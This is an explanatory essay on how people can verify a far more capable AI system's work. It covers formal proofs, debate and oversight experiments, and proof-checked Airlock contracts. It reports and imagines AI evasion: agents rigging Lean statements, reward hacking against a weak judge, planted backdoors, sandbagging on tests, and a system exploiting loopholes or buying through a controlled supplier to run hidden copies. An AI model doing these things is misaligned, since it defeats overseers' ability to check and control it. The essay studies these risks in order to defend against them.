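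Joachim Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under his supervision and that has its own proof of soundness. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. Lean's official kernel checked this proof. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner added a second version that a false proof would also have to get past. He used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method.

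Both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as did the official kernel and several checkers written by other people. All of them checked an inert export of the proof, which any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not affect. The islanders could copy most of this procedure, but they would have to decide how much to rely on checkers written by an AI.

### What a readable explanation adds

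A written explanation is a poor substitute for a formal check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-based refereeing tool, OSVerify, that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's reviewers had missed all of these mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, an AI model repaired a faulty proof and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a different error that invalidated the proof. A stronger prover could write explanations with errors that are even harder to find.

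An explanation can also mislead when it comes with a correct formal proof. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's announced result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so Lean's acceptance of the formal proof is no evidence that the written one is correct. If the island's system sent the council a friendly summary with its proof, the council would have to remember that the machine had checked only the proof.

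Mathematicians also want explanations so that they can use the ideas. By late November they had only begun to extract them from Alpöge's code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas of the argument, divides the proof into 14 components. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code, while the rest builds the tools it needs. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove.

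The islanders can enforce the chlorine term without any of this. They need to know that the software behaves as described in the statement, and they can check that by running the kernel on the proof. They would need to understand the proof if they wanted to adapt the software themselves.

### When the statement is new or long

Mathematicians could accept Alpöge's proof within a day because they had known for more than a century what it was supposed to prove. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had a similar advantage because the hypothesis was already familiar, although Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate it, called OpenAI's first version of the refutation unreadable.

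OpenAI's Yang–Mills result, announced in October 2026, was harder to judge. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's model produced such a proof in Lean. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, then examined the result. In an early report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the formal definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

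The experts found that OpenAI's theorem was at first slightly too weak. This kind of theorem establishes that something with certain properties exists, and if it lists too few properties, something else may have them all. For example, proving that an animal with four legs and a tail exists does not prove that horses exist. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues say that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on, which no check of the theorem could have revealed.

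Some statements are too long for anyone to take in easily. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. A formal statement of it has to define them all. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof, and Buzzard estimates that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library that AI wrote. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

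Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for the classification, which mathematicians already accepted. If someone had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the list would probably be missing a group, and the statement would be false and impossible to prove.

The same reasoning would not protect the islanders if the system had written both the statement and the proof. A dishonest system would choose mistakes in the statement that left it provable. It might define "safe water" so loosely that almost any software met the definition, then supply a correct proof. The kernel would accept the proof, and so would any extra checkers.

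The Yang–Mills experts showed one way to deal with this, which is to list consequences the intended statement should have and demand proofs of those too. A person might be able to read each of these tests even if the full definition is too long to read. For safe water, the islanders could ask for a proof that no tap ever delivers chlorine above a stated level. But these tests catch only the loopholes that the people writing them think of, and a much more capable party may find others.

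### Software that comes with a proof

Lean can check software as well as mathematics. De Moura told The Peterman Post that people can use Lean to check what they care about in a program if they can express it in mathematics. Companies already do this for code in everyday use. In July 2026, Microsoft Research reported on proofs about algorithms in SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library, according to the Lean project's news page.

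AI models have made such proofs much easier to produce in bulk. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents on CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. For each function, an agent wrote a line-by-line copy in Lean, tested it against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and proved theorems about the copy. A second agent had to accept the result. By 9 November, the accepted work covered 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython. Coverage ranged from 9% of the standard library to all of the grammar rules.

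Writing the proofs forced the agents to say exactly what each function does in unusual cases, which led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs were small, but about 55 could crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems, however, are about the Lean copies, so if a copy differs from the original on an input nobody tested, the proof does not show what the original will do.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that avoids this difficulty. It covers everything one program does on Linux, from start to finish, in the machine code of ordinary PC processors. Programmers usually write in a more readable language and use a program called a compiler to translate it into machine code. Because the proof covers the instructions the computer will run, a faulty compiler can't invalidate it. People must still trust the mathematical description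 of the processor and of Linux.

A proof of this kind would suit the waterworks, because the islanders could confirm that the program in the pump controller matched the one in the proof byte for byte. The statement would also have to describe the pumps, pipes and sensors, since the program affects the water only through them.

Someone would then have to read that statement. The agents that worked on Python proved 18,898 theorems and lemmas. Many are only intermediate steps, but reading them all at one minute each would take 315 hours. Andrews and Zhang had another AI agent decide whether to accept each function. The islanders could not give this task to the system they were trying to check.

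They could instead insist that every guarantee use definitions that people had written and agreed on beforehand, as mathematicians had done with the Riemann hypothesis. That would probably work for chlorine, which chemists have measured for a long time. It would be much less useful if the system invented a way of cleaning water that depended on chemistry no one on the island knew. The guarantee would then need new definitions, and someone other than the system would have to notice if those definitions were too weak. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof went to five people who had spent much of their careers on the subject, but no islander would have comparable experience of a science the system had just invented.

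## Work that has no cheap check

Much of what the islanders want from the system could never come with a proof. It might advise the council to close two of the island's five schools, or propose a sea wall for the harbour. The council could take as long to judge such advice properly as to work out its own plan, and might still judge wrongly.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks a great deal of work has no easy check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that people who study P and NP get the misleading impression that checking is generally easier than finding, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. They can conclude only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation."

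### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample is about whether a computer program eventually halts or runs for ever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no single method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

To see why, suppose that some method H could always determine correctly whether a program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it halts exactly when H outputs that it won't, so H is wrong about D.

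Several readers objected that the example compares two different tasks, since the writer can choose an easy program while the checker must deal with any program. One offered a more practical case. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who receives only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied that a checker doesn't have to settle every case. If he asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments to check it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, if he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he can say "try again."

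Wentworth answered that this works only if the bad cases look unclear. An adversary can search for a case that the checker will confidently get wrong and will offer that one. The sand merchant has no reason to do this, but the island's system might.

### Asking for the proof as well

A checker of computer programs can reject unclear cases in a way that an adversary can't exploit. The approach starts from Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no method can decide for every program whether it has that property.

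Suppose the islanders want to know whether a pump controller will ever order a dangerous dose of chlorine. For any program M that has no connection to the pumps, someone could build a controller that runs M, then orders a dangerous dose if M halts. This controller is dangerous exactly when M halts, so a method that correctly sorted all controllers into safe and dangerous would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

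The theorem still allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that a sound checker for a property of this kind must miss some programs that have it. The checker never has to accept a program that lacks the property, however cleverly the program is written.

A proof assistant is a checker of this sort, so the islanders can demand a valid proof with every program and reject any that lacks one. Some safe controllers will have no proof of safety. Otherwise, one could decide whether M halts by running M while searching for a proof of safety, since eventually either M would halt or the search would find a proof. An honest system may therefore have to give up a good design and look for another whose safety it can prove, but a dishonest system gains nothing from this.

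Cousot and colleagues also prove a version of the claim that checking is easier than finding. Any method that finds properties of programs can be converted into an equally powerful method of checking them, but the reverse is not always possible when there are infinitely many properties. This helps the islanders only with properties they can write down.

### Refrigerators, code and research

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth writes that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would expect to find flaws he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same problem when people hand safety research over to AI systems, because the people won't know what to look for.

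Christiano thinks nearly the opposite about most technical work. He thinks it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and much easier to test a graphics chip than to build it. Some people who replied to Wentworth's post made a similar point about household goods, noting that people can tell a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. Others replied that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who claims that checking is easier than finding, not that it is easy.

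That distinction explains much of the disagreement, and it matters a great deal for an agreement between unequal parties. A shopper who can't find the faults in a refrigerator can't build a better one either, so buying it still makes sense. But the islanders have to find out whether the system has broken the agreement. If they can't, it doesn't help them that designing their own waterworks would have been even harder.

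The examples that support Wentworth's view are hard to check for different reasons. In some, nobody can state the goal exactly. In others, the effects appear only later, or an opponent has placed a flaw where the checker won't notice it.

### Goals nobody can state exactly

Wentworth can't write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. A formal proof wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. One reader pointed out that more computing power wouldn't help either. Counting the solutions to a large formula may take far too long, but the procedure is easy to describe. Nobody can describe even a very slow procedure for choosing the refrigerator, or for checking the promise not to mislead the council.

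Research advice is another example, and UK AISI has asked for better ways to measure how well AI systems give it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure something close to this in *TASTE* ("The AI Safety Taste Evaluation") by asking experienced researchers to choose between proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the final 92 pairs used only judgments in which they had reported strong confidence. Even so, the estimated agreement between an experienced researcher and the final verdicts was only 77%.

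The best AI model agreed with the verdicts 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would do that well about one time in 25.

Nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research, so the result doesn't establish that the researchers have better judgement than the models. A reader of the post about *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The result does show that there is little to check against when experts' preferences are the only standard, though it can't show how those experts would fare against a proposal written to exploit their preferences.

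### Effects that show only later

Some faults are easy to recognise once they have done damage. Wentworth says he noticed that desks and screens put his neck at an awkward angle only when it became sore. But a failure doesn't always reveal its cause. He also imagines a product with 100 parts, each made by a different worker, that fails on its only launch. The worker who made one of the connectors may never learn whether that part caused the failure.

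The sea wall has both problems. Suppose it has to withstand a storm that comes once a century on average. The chance that no such storm comes in the first 20 years is about 82%, so a badly designed wall would probably look as good as a sound one for two decades. If it then failed, the islanders would have to work out whether the cause was the design, the concrete or an unusually bad storm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks this kind of difficulty rules out checking the plans that matter most. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he considers a "pivotal act", roughly an action large enough to protect the world from other, more dangerous AI systems. People can't perform one now, so an AI that planned one would have to know things about the world that they don't, and they couldn't work out all the plan's consequences from their own knowledge. He compares this with showing an air conditioner's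 design to someone from the thirteenth century, who still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold.

Christiano considers Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because it doesn't fit his experience of research and development. He notes that it was far easier for physicists to confirm that general relativity explains known phenomena than it would have been to invent the theory. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people can check only what they could have thought of, but it is less convincing about plans, because physicists had decades to test relativity against observations that nobody had arranged to fool them, and they could survive being wrong.

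The history of refrigeration supports each of them in part. In the 1930s, people who bought refrigerators cooled with chlorofluorocarbons could check that the food stayed cold, even if they knew no chemistry. But they had no easy way to check for the effect that turned out to matter most. Chemists did not warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

Checking an agreement does require less than Yudkowsky has in mind. The islanders need to know whether a plan breaks any of the system's promises, not whether all its consequences will be good. If a promise is about a particular effect, such as the level of chlorine at the tap, they can measure it. But to check a promise to do the island no lasting harm, they would again have to judge all the plan's consequences.

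### Flaws placed to escape notice

Even honest mistakes can be hard to find. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. A party that plants an error deliberately can make it much harder to find by putting it where readers are least likely to look.

Wentworth argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. He says almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either. He thinks people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud to delegate work to AI.

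Christiano accepts that an attacker has an advantage, since the attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to watch everywhere, but he proposes using other AI systems to look for flaws. Finding a security hole in a program may be extremely hard, but others can usually confirm it quickly when someone points it out. If they can't follow the explanation, the finder can prove the point by breaking into the system. Christiano looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had shown them.

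Wentworth was not reassured. He argued that people would mostly fail to notice the existence of flaws they couldn't recognise even when shown them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. Christiano replied that this is partly testable, because one can look for flaws that take an expert 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and that he had not seen any.

Another reader raised what seems to be the more serious problem for the islanders, which is that people can fix every flaw an AI points out without ever learning whether any remain. A known flaw is a certificate that a program is bad, but there may be no certificate that an unproved program is good. Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the maker of a machine-learning model can plant a flaw in it that no inspector with limited computing power can detect. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment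 Researchers* discusses a less contrived version of the danger, in which models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow.

### How weaker judges have done

Researchers have begun to measure how well a weaker party copes with a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer faced an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They measured general ability by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in 11.

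"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" fits lines relating a model's general ability to its skill as overseer and as opponent, then uses them to estimate an overseer's chance of success against an opponent 400 Elo points stronger. The estimates assume that the overseer works in stages, first checking a slightly stronger model, which then helps check a still stronger one.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
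|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group of five villagers identify one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimated rates fall further as the gap grows.

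These results may be too gloomy, because although more capable models in Backdoor Code produced working backdoors more often, those backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than working ones from weaker models. The results may also be too hopeful, since the opponents were acting a part because a prompt told them to, and many of their backdoors would have been obvious to a person. A system that was really trying to hide something could put far more effort into it.

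Human judges have done somewhat better with debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from non-experts, who chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. The debate group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic.

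Another group questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned it. This group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the conversation did not help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes similar results from earlier studies, including one in which human advisers caused many errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. The islanders would usually be in this position, with one very capable adviser and nobody of equal ability to contradict it.

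Even after reading a debate, people chose the false statement more than 40% of the time. Their confidence was a useful but limited guide to whether they were right. A quarter of the judgments they made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were wrong. The island's council might do better by voting. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgments of small groups and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve the results.

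AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic of equal strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right.

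The critic helped in three of the five pairs, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to test. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what it had been told without checking it. In one of the successful pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%, yet the judge's score rose by 14 percentage points when it had a critic. This is good evidence that a judge can use help on problems it can't solve. But the critic could point to an input on which a program failed, or a square that broke a pattern, and the judge could look for itself, whereas there is no such test for advice about schools.

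The stronger party can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its answer. Nobody had told the model to deceive the judge, but the judge accepted more and more answers while the share that were correct began to fall. When the researchers added a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's best accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%.

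The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words solved this. Kenton and colleagues think such training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. They could see the problem because they could compare the judge's verdicts with the right answers, which the islanders would not have.

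Yudkowsky proposed a more direct test of advice from liars in 2023, and volunteers on the forum LessWrong tried it under the name Deception Chess. In the basic format, a weak player faces a stronger opponent and takes advice from three players who are stronger still. One adviser is honest, and the other two secretly want the weak player to lose. All three can give plausible reasons for the moves they suggest. The volunteers played too few games to establish a success rate, but the result of each game shows whether the advice worked, without relying on anyone's opinion. The liars were human, though, and may be a poor guide to what a far more capable adviser could do.

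Any experiment on an adversary far beyond human ability would also be hard to trust. MIRI's essay warns that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to mislead people, including about how capable it is. If the islanders tested their judgement against the system, it could lose on purpose and leave them overconfident.

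## Writing an agreement so that compliance can be checked

The islanders cannot reliably tell how well their judgement would stand up to the system, so they have good reason to build the agreement, as far as they can, around terms they can check without relying on that judgement.

### Claims and conduct

A proof shows that a statement follows from certain assumptions, but it can't show that a chlorine sensor is in the water main rather than in a bucket of clean water, or that nothing happened in a building nobody visited. Even with a perfect method of checking claims, the islanders may therefore know very little about what the system does.

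"This payment is within budget" is an easy claim to check. It depends on the budget, the amount already committed and the size of the payment. If one ledger holds all three figures and no money can move without it, a clerk can check the claim with one addition.

"No copy of the system is running outside the data centre" looks like the same sort of statement, and a proof of it could be just as short:

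- this list contains every machine that could run a copy;
- no machine on the list is running one;
- therefore no copy is running.

The logic is trivial, but the first line is hard to establish because reasoning alone can't show that a list of real machines is complete. Someone has to look for the machines, or count them as they leave the factory. The claim that no setting of the 100 switches obeys every rule didn't have this problem, because the rules define all 2¹⁰⁰ settings.

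Random inspections wouldn't reliably find a copy either, because a small sample is likely to expose only widespread cheating, as with the letters about the harbour. If one computer in a million is running a copy, 90 random inspections have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of finding it.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, name two conditions that must hold before a proof about records protects anyone. Fidelity means the records continue to match the world. Adequacy means that if the records comply with the contract, the parties have the protection they wanted. A signature on a sensor reading shows where the reading came from, but the reading can still be false, so a signature provides only part of fidelity.

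### What an enforcer can establish

In the 1980s Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of contracts that leave things out. It relies on a distinction between what the parties can observe and what they can verify to an outsider such as a court. Suppose a teacher stops preparing lessons. The teacher and the head can both observe this, but neither could verify it to a judge, so a clause that cut the teacher's pay for poor preparation would be almost worthless.

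The promise not to mislead the council has this weakness. After a year of briefings, every councillor may be convinced that the system slants them, and the system may know that they are right, but the councillors would still have no evidence to show a court. Often the islanders will be worse off than the head because they won't notice the breach. Models of incomplete contracts usually assume that both parties see what happened and only the court does not, which is a poor assumption when one party is much more capable than the other.

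Contracts also have gaps because nobody can foresee every event, describe each one exactly, or negotiate about them all. Grossman and Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. The islanders would therefore be wise to keep ownership of the data centre and its power lines. But ownership helps only with decisions they know someone is making. If the system finds a use for the building's wiring that nobody had imagined, the council may never learn that there was a decision to make.

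Courts fill some gaps in an agreement by asking what the parties meant. A program that checks formal terms can't do this, so both sides know exactly what it will accept, but any gap remains until they agree how to fill it.

### Searching for loopholes

A loophole is an action that follows every written term of an agreement but defeats its purpose. Loopholes are harder to find than to recognise, which puts the islanders at a disadvantage. They could often recognise one if someone showed it to them, but the system is better at finding loopholes and has no reason to share them. The council might spend a year on the draft, while the system can keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts.

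This argument extends others' warnings about less extreme cases. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agent trying to get the most out of a contract will exploit exactly those places where its clauses depart from its purpose. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, warns that states' AI agents may exploit loopholes in treaties, whether or not they are ordered to. If the capability gap is permanent, the danger probably grows, because the wording stays the same while the stronger party gets better at finding ways around it.

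AI agents have already exploited loopholes in formal checks. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents submitting proofs to a system that used Lean changed the notation so that the statement they had to prove became trivially true, then gave a valid proof of it.

When tests are fixed, a cheat also knows what it can get away with. Glaser, Barak and Goldston make this point in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* about inspections that look only for agreed properties of a warhead. If the test confirms that a container holds at least two kilograms of plutonium, a country whose warheads each contain four kilograms knows it can remove half and still pass.

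The islanders could make the search harder by listing what the system may do instead of what it may not do. Anything they failed to imagine would then be forbidden. But some useful permissions have almost unlimited effects. For example, a system that may send messages to suppliers can try to persuade them of anything.

They could also have other AI systems look for loopholes before signing. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest agents that would translate the parties' wishes into formal clauses and then look for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but not the wishes. For a holiday, such an agent might find that the contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. This would catch many ordinary mistakes, but it would be less reassuring if the island's system were much better at finding loopholes than any helper the islanders could get.

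*Treaty-Following AI* proposes instead that developers build agents to refuse any instruction that breaches a treaty. The agent would read the treaty in ordinary language and apply the rules of interpretation that lawyers use. This could help with terms that nobody can formalise, and it might lead an agent to respect a treaty's intent as well as its wording. But the article is about states that bind AI agents acting for them. On the island, the system would interpret its own obligations, so the islanders would need some other reason to trust its reading.

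### Programs that carry their own proofs

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the whole machine, can accept programs from untrusted sources. Programs run fast inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious one could do great damage there. The paper's solution is for the kernel to publish a safety policy and accept only programs that come with a formal proof of compliance.

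Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* set out the method in detail in 1997. The kernel computes a logical statement from the program's instructions, and if the statement is true, the program obeys the policy. The program's author has to supply the proof, and the kernel only has to check it. Necula divided the work this way on the intuition that "proof checking is believed to be much easier than proof generation".

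The kernel can check a program without identifying its author or using cryptography. If someone tampers with the instructions, the kernel computes a different statement, and the old proof will normally fail. If it still passes, the altered program is safe too. The method also saves time, because the kernel checks each program once and then runs it without further checks. Necula reports that network traffic filters written this way ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in a standard safe language.

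At the time, producing the proofs was the main obstacle, and Necula doubted that his method would work for programs of realistic size. AI systems have since made proofs far easier to produce. On the island, proof-carrying code would suit the pump controller, which has to react within a fraction of a second, leaving no time for a new proof each time. But much of the system's work involves new decisions, such as whom to pay and what to send, and one proof about a fixed program can't settle those in advance.

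### A check before every action

The next step was to require a proof with each action. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro describes "provable contracts", which he and Tegmark proposed in 2023. An AI submits an action with a proof that the action obeys the contract, and a gatekeeper carries it out only if the proof is correct. Omohundro thinks this is safer than having people approve each action, because people are slow and the AI could manipulate them. He thinks people should write the rules instead.

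In October 2026 Ciliberto and colleagues published a version that protects the AI's side of the bargain as well. Their main example is a family's AI that hires a travel agency's AI, and the procedure goes as follows:

1. The parties sign a formal contract. It contains clauses that must hold at every instant, a goal that counts as finishing the job, and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes.
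2. They confirm that an agreed program, called the Airlock, is running. The Airlock holds whatever is at stake, such as the agency's fee and the family's passport. The agency's agent runs inside it and can affect the outside world only through a fixed list of tools, such as one for booking a hotel.
3. To use a tool, the agent submits a request with a proof attached.
4. The Airlock works out what the proof has to show and checks it. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the request. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent can try again.
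5. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays it, and the family can't refuse. If the deadline comes first, the family gets the money back.

Step 4 is a pre-action check, so a request that would break a clause never takes effect. The Airlock has a model of each tool, which lists every state the tool might lead to, including states partway through, such as a payment in transit. Write C(*s*) for "state *s* satisfies the clauses". The agent must prove that

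C(*s*′) holds for every state *s*′ that the action could lead to from *s*,

and it must prove this for every compliant state *s* that looks the same to it as the present one. The agent therefore can't benefit from what it doesn't know. The model must also list at least one possible outcome. Without that rule, an agent could request an action that the model doesn't cover and truthfully claim that every listed outcome is harmless, because there are none.

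The world keeps changing while an agent writes proofs, so the Airlock also acts between requests. Suppose the agent has rented computers at 100 euros a minute and they take ten minutes to shut down. The Airlock has to start the shutdown while at least 1,000 euros of the budget remain.

For clauses that need judgement, the parties appoint an expert when they sign, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to accept its verdicts. In the travel contract, every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating. The expert then rates the hotel 5, and asking again returns the same recorded rating. This makes an observable quality verifiable. But the clause now depends on the expert's judgement of the hotel, and as Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, someone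 could write a hotel's description to get a higher rating from the expert.

### Buying three pumps

Suppose the council sets aside 200,000 euros for three new pumps for the waterworks. If the system buys all three within 90 days, it gets a month's use of a spare bank of processors. The Airlock holds the access codes for the processors and the credentials for the payment account.

Ciliberto and colleagues describe a payment ledger that suits this agreement. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction, it records the most that the supplier may charge. Under the clause, these recorded limits must never add up to more than the budget. The table shows example requests from the system.

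| Request | Recorded limits so far | What the system must prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pump, up to €90,000 | €0 | 90,000 ≤ 200,000 | Airlock pays |
| Second pump, up to €60,000 | €90,000 | 150,000 ≤ 200,000 | Airlock pays |
| Third pump, up to €55,000 | €150,000 | 205,000 ≤ 200,000 | No proof exists |
| Third pump from another supplier, up to €48,000 | €150,000 | 198,000 ≤ 200,000 | Airlock pays |

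The order of events matters. If the Airlock recorded a payment only when the receipt arrived, the system could send two instructions for 150,000 euros each before either receipt came in. With the ledger, each supplier's charge is at most the limit that the payment company enforces, which in turn is at most the limit in the ledger. Adding up all the orders gives

total charges ≤ total recorded limits ≤ €200,000.

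This caution can block harmless purchases. If the first supplier ends up charging only 84,000 euros, the 55,000-euro pump would have brought total spending to at most 199,000, but the system still couldn't have bought it because the ledger never lowers a limit.

But the method is more flexible than a simple rule. A cap of 66,000 euros on each order would also protect the budget, but it would have ruled out the first pump. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule based on the same models and information can allow an action their condition forbids.

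The goal is met when the record contains three signed delivery notes from the harbour office and three successful pump tests. With only two of each, the system's request for the codes fails. Once the record is complete, the system proves that it has met the goal and receives the codes as its reward, which the islanders can't withhold even if the council has changed its mind. The system doesn't have to reveal how it chose the suppliers or let anyone rewind it, and the islanders get a spending limit that doesn't depend on its honesty.

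The proof doesn't guarantee that the pumps are worth the money. The contract doesn't require the suppliers to be independent of the system. The system could secretly control a company on the mainland, pay it 90,000 euros for a pump worth 40,000, and have it spend the difference on computers to run a forbidden copy. This would never violate the spending clause. The council could restrict the system to a list of approved suppliers, but the system might then make a private arrangement with one of them.

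### Who has to be trusted

Ciliberto and colleagues' main theorem, whose proof has been checked in Lean, guarantees that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. If fidelity and adequacy hold, the guarantee extends from the records to the world. None of the assumptions requires the agent to be honest or limits its intelligence, so the theorem applies equally to a weak agent and a far more capable one.

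The guarantee rests on assumptions about everything around the agent: the proof checker and the Airlock work correctly, the models include everything the tools can do, and outside services behave as described. The guarantee would fail if, for example, a payment company let a supplier exceed its limit or a harbour clerk signed for an empty crate.

The agent must also have no way to affect what the contract protects except through the Airlock. This would be very hard to ensure on the island, where the system already runs the power grid and writes much of the software. The islanders can't fix the problem by adding everything the system might do while bypassing the Airlock to the models. If those actions could break a clause at any moment, no request would be provably safe, and the Airlock would have to reject every request.

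Ciliberto and colleagues propose that a third party trusted by both sides run the Airlock, but they want the two sides to depend on that party as little as possible. The software is open, and remote attestation lets each side confirm from a distance which version is running. The processor signs a report about the software loaded on it, so both sides are also trusting the processor's maker. AMD's version of remote attestation, which the paper cites as an example, uses elliptic-curve signatures, so this part of the arrangement is only computationally sound. It relies on the kind of assumption that has looked less safe since October 2026.

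If the islanders ran the Airlock themselves, the system would have to trust them not to tamper with it. If a company elsewhere ran it, both sides would depend on that company, which the system might be able to deceive or bribe.

Ciliberto and colleagues report no practical trial. They want future tests to measure whether contracts capture what people intend, whether agents can find proofs in time, and what resources the whole process requires. They also warn that an Airlock that rejected every request should not count as a success. Their guarantee prevents forbidden actions but doesn't ensure useful ones, and it covers only one agent under one contract. The contract may also harm people outside it, since a party that can make a binding promise may also be able to make a more credible threat.

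### Factory gates

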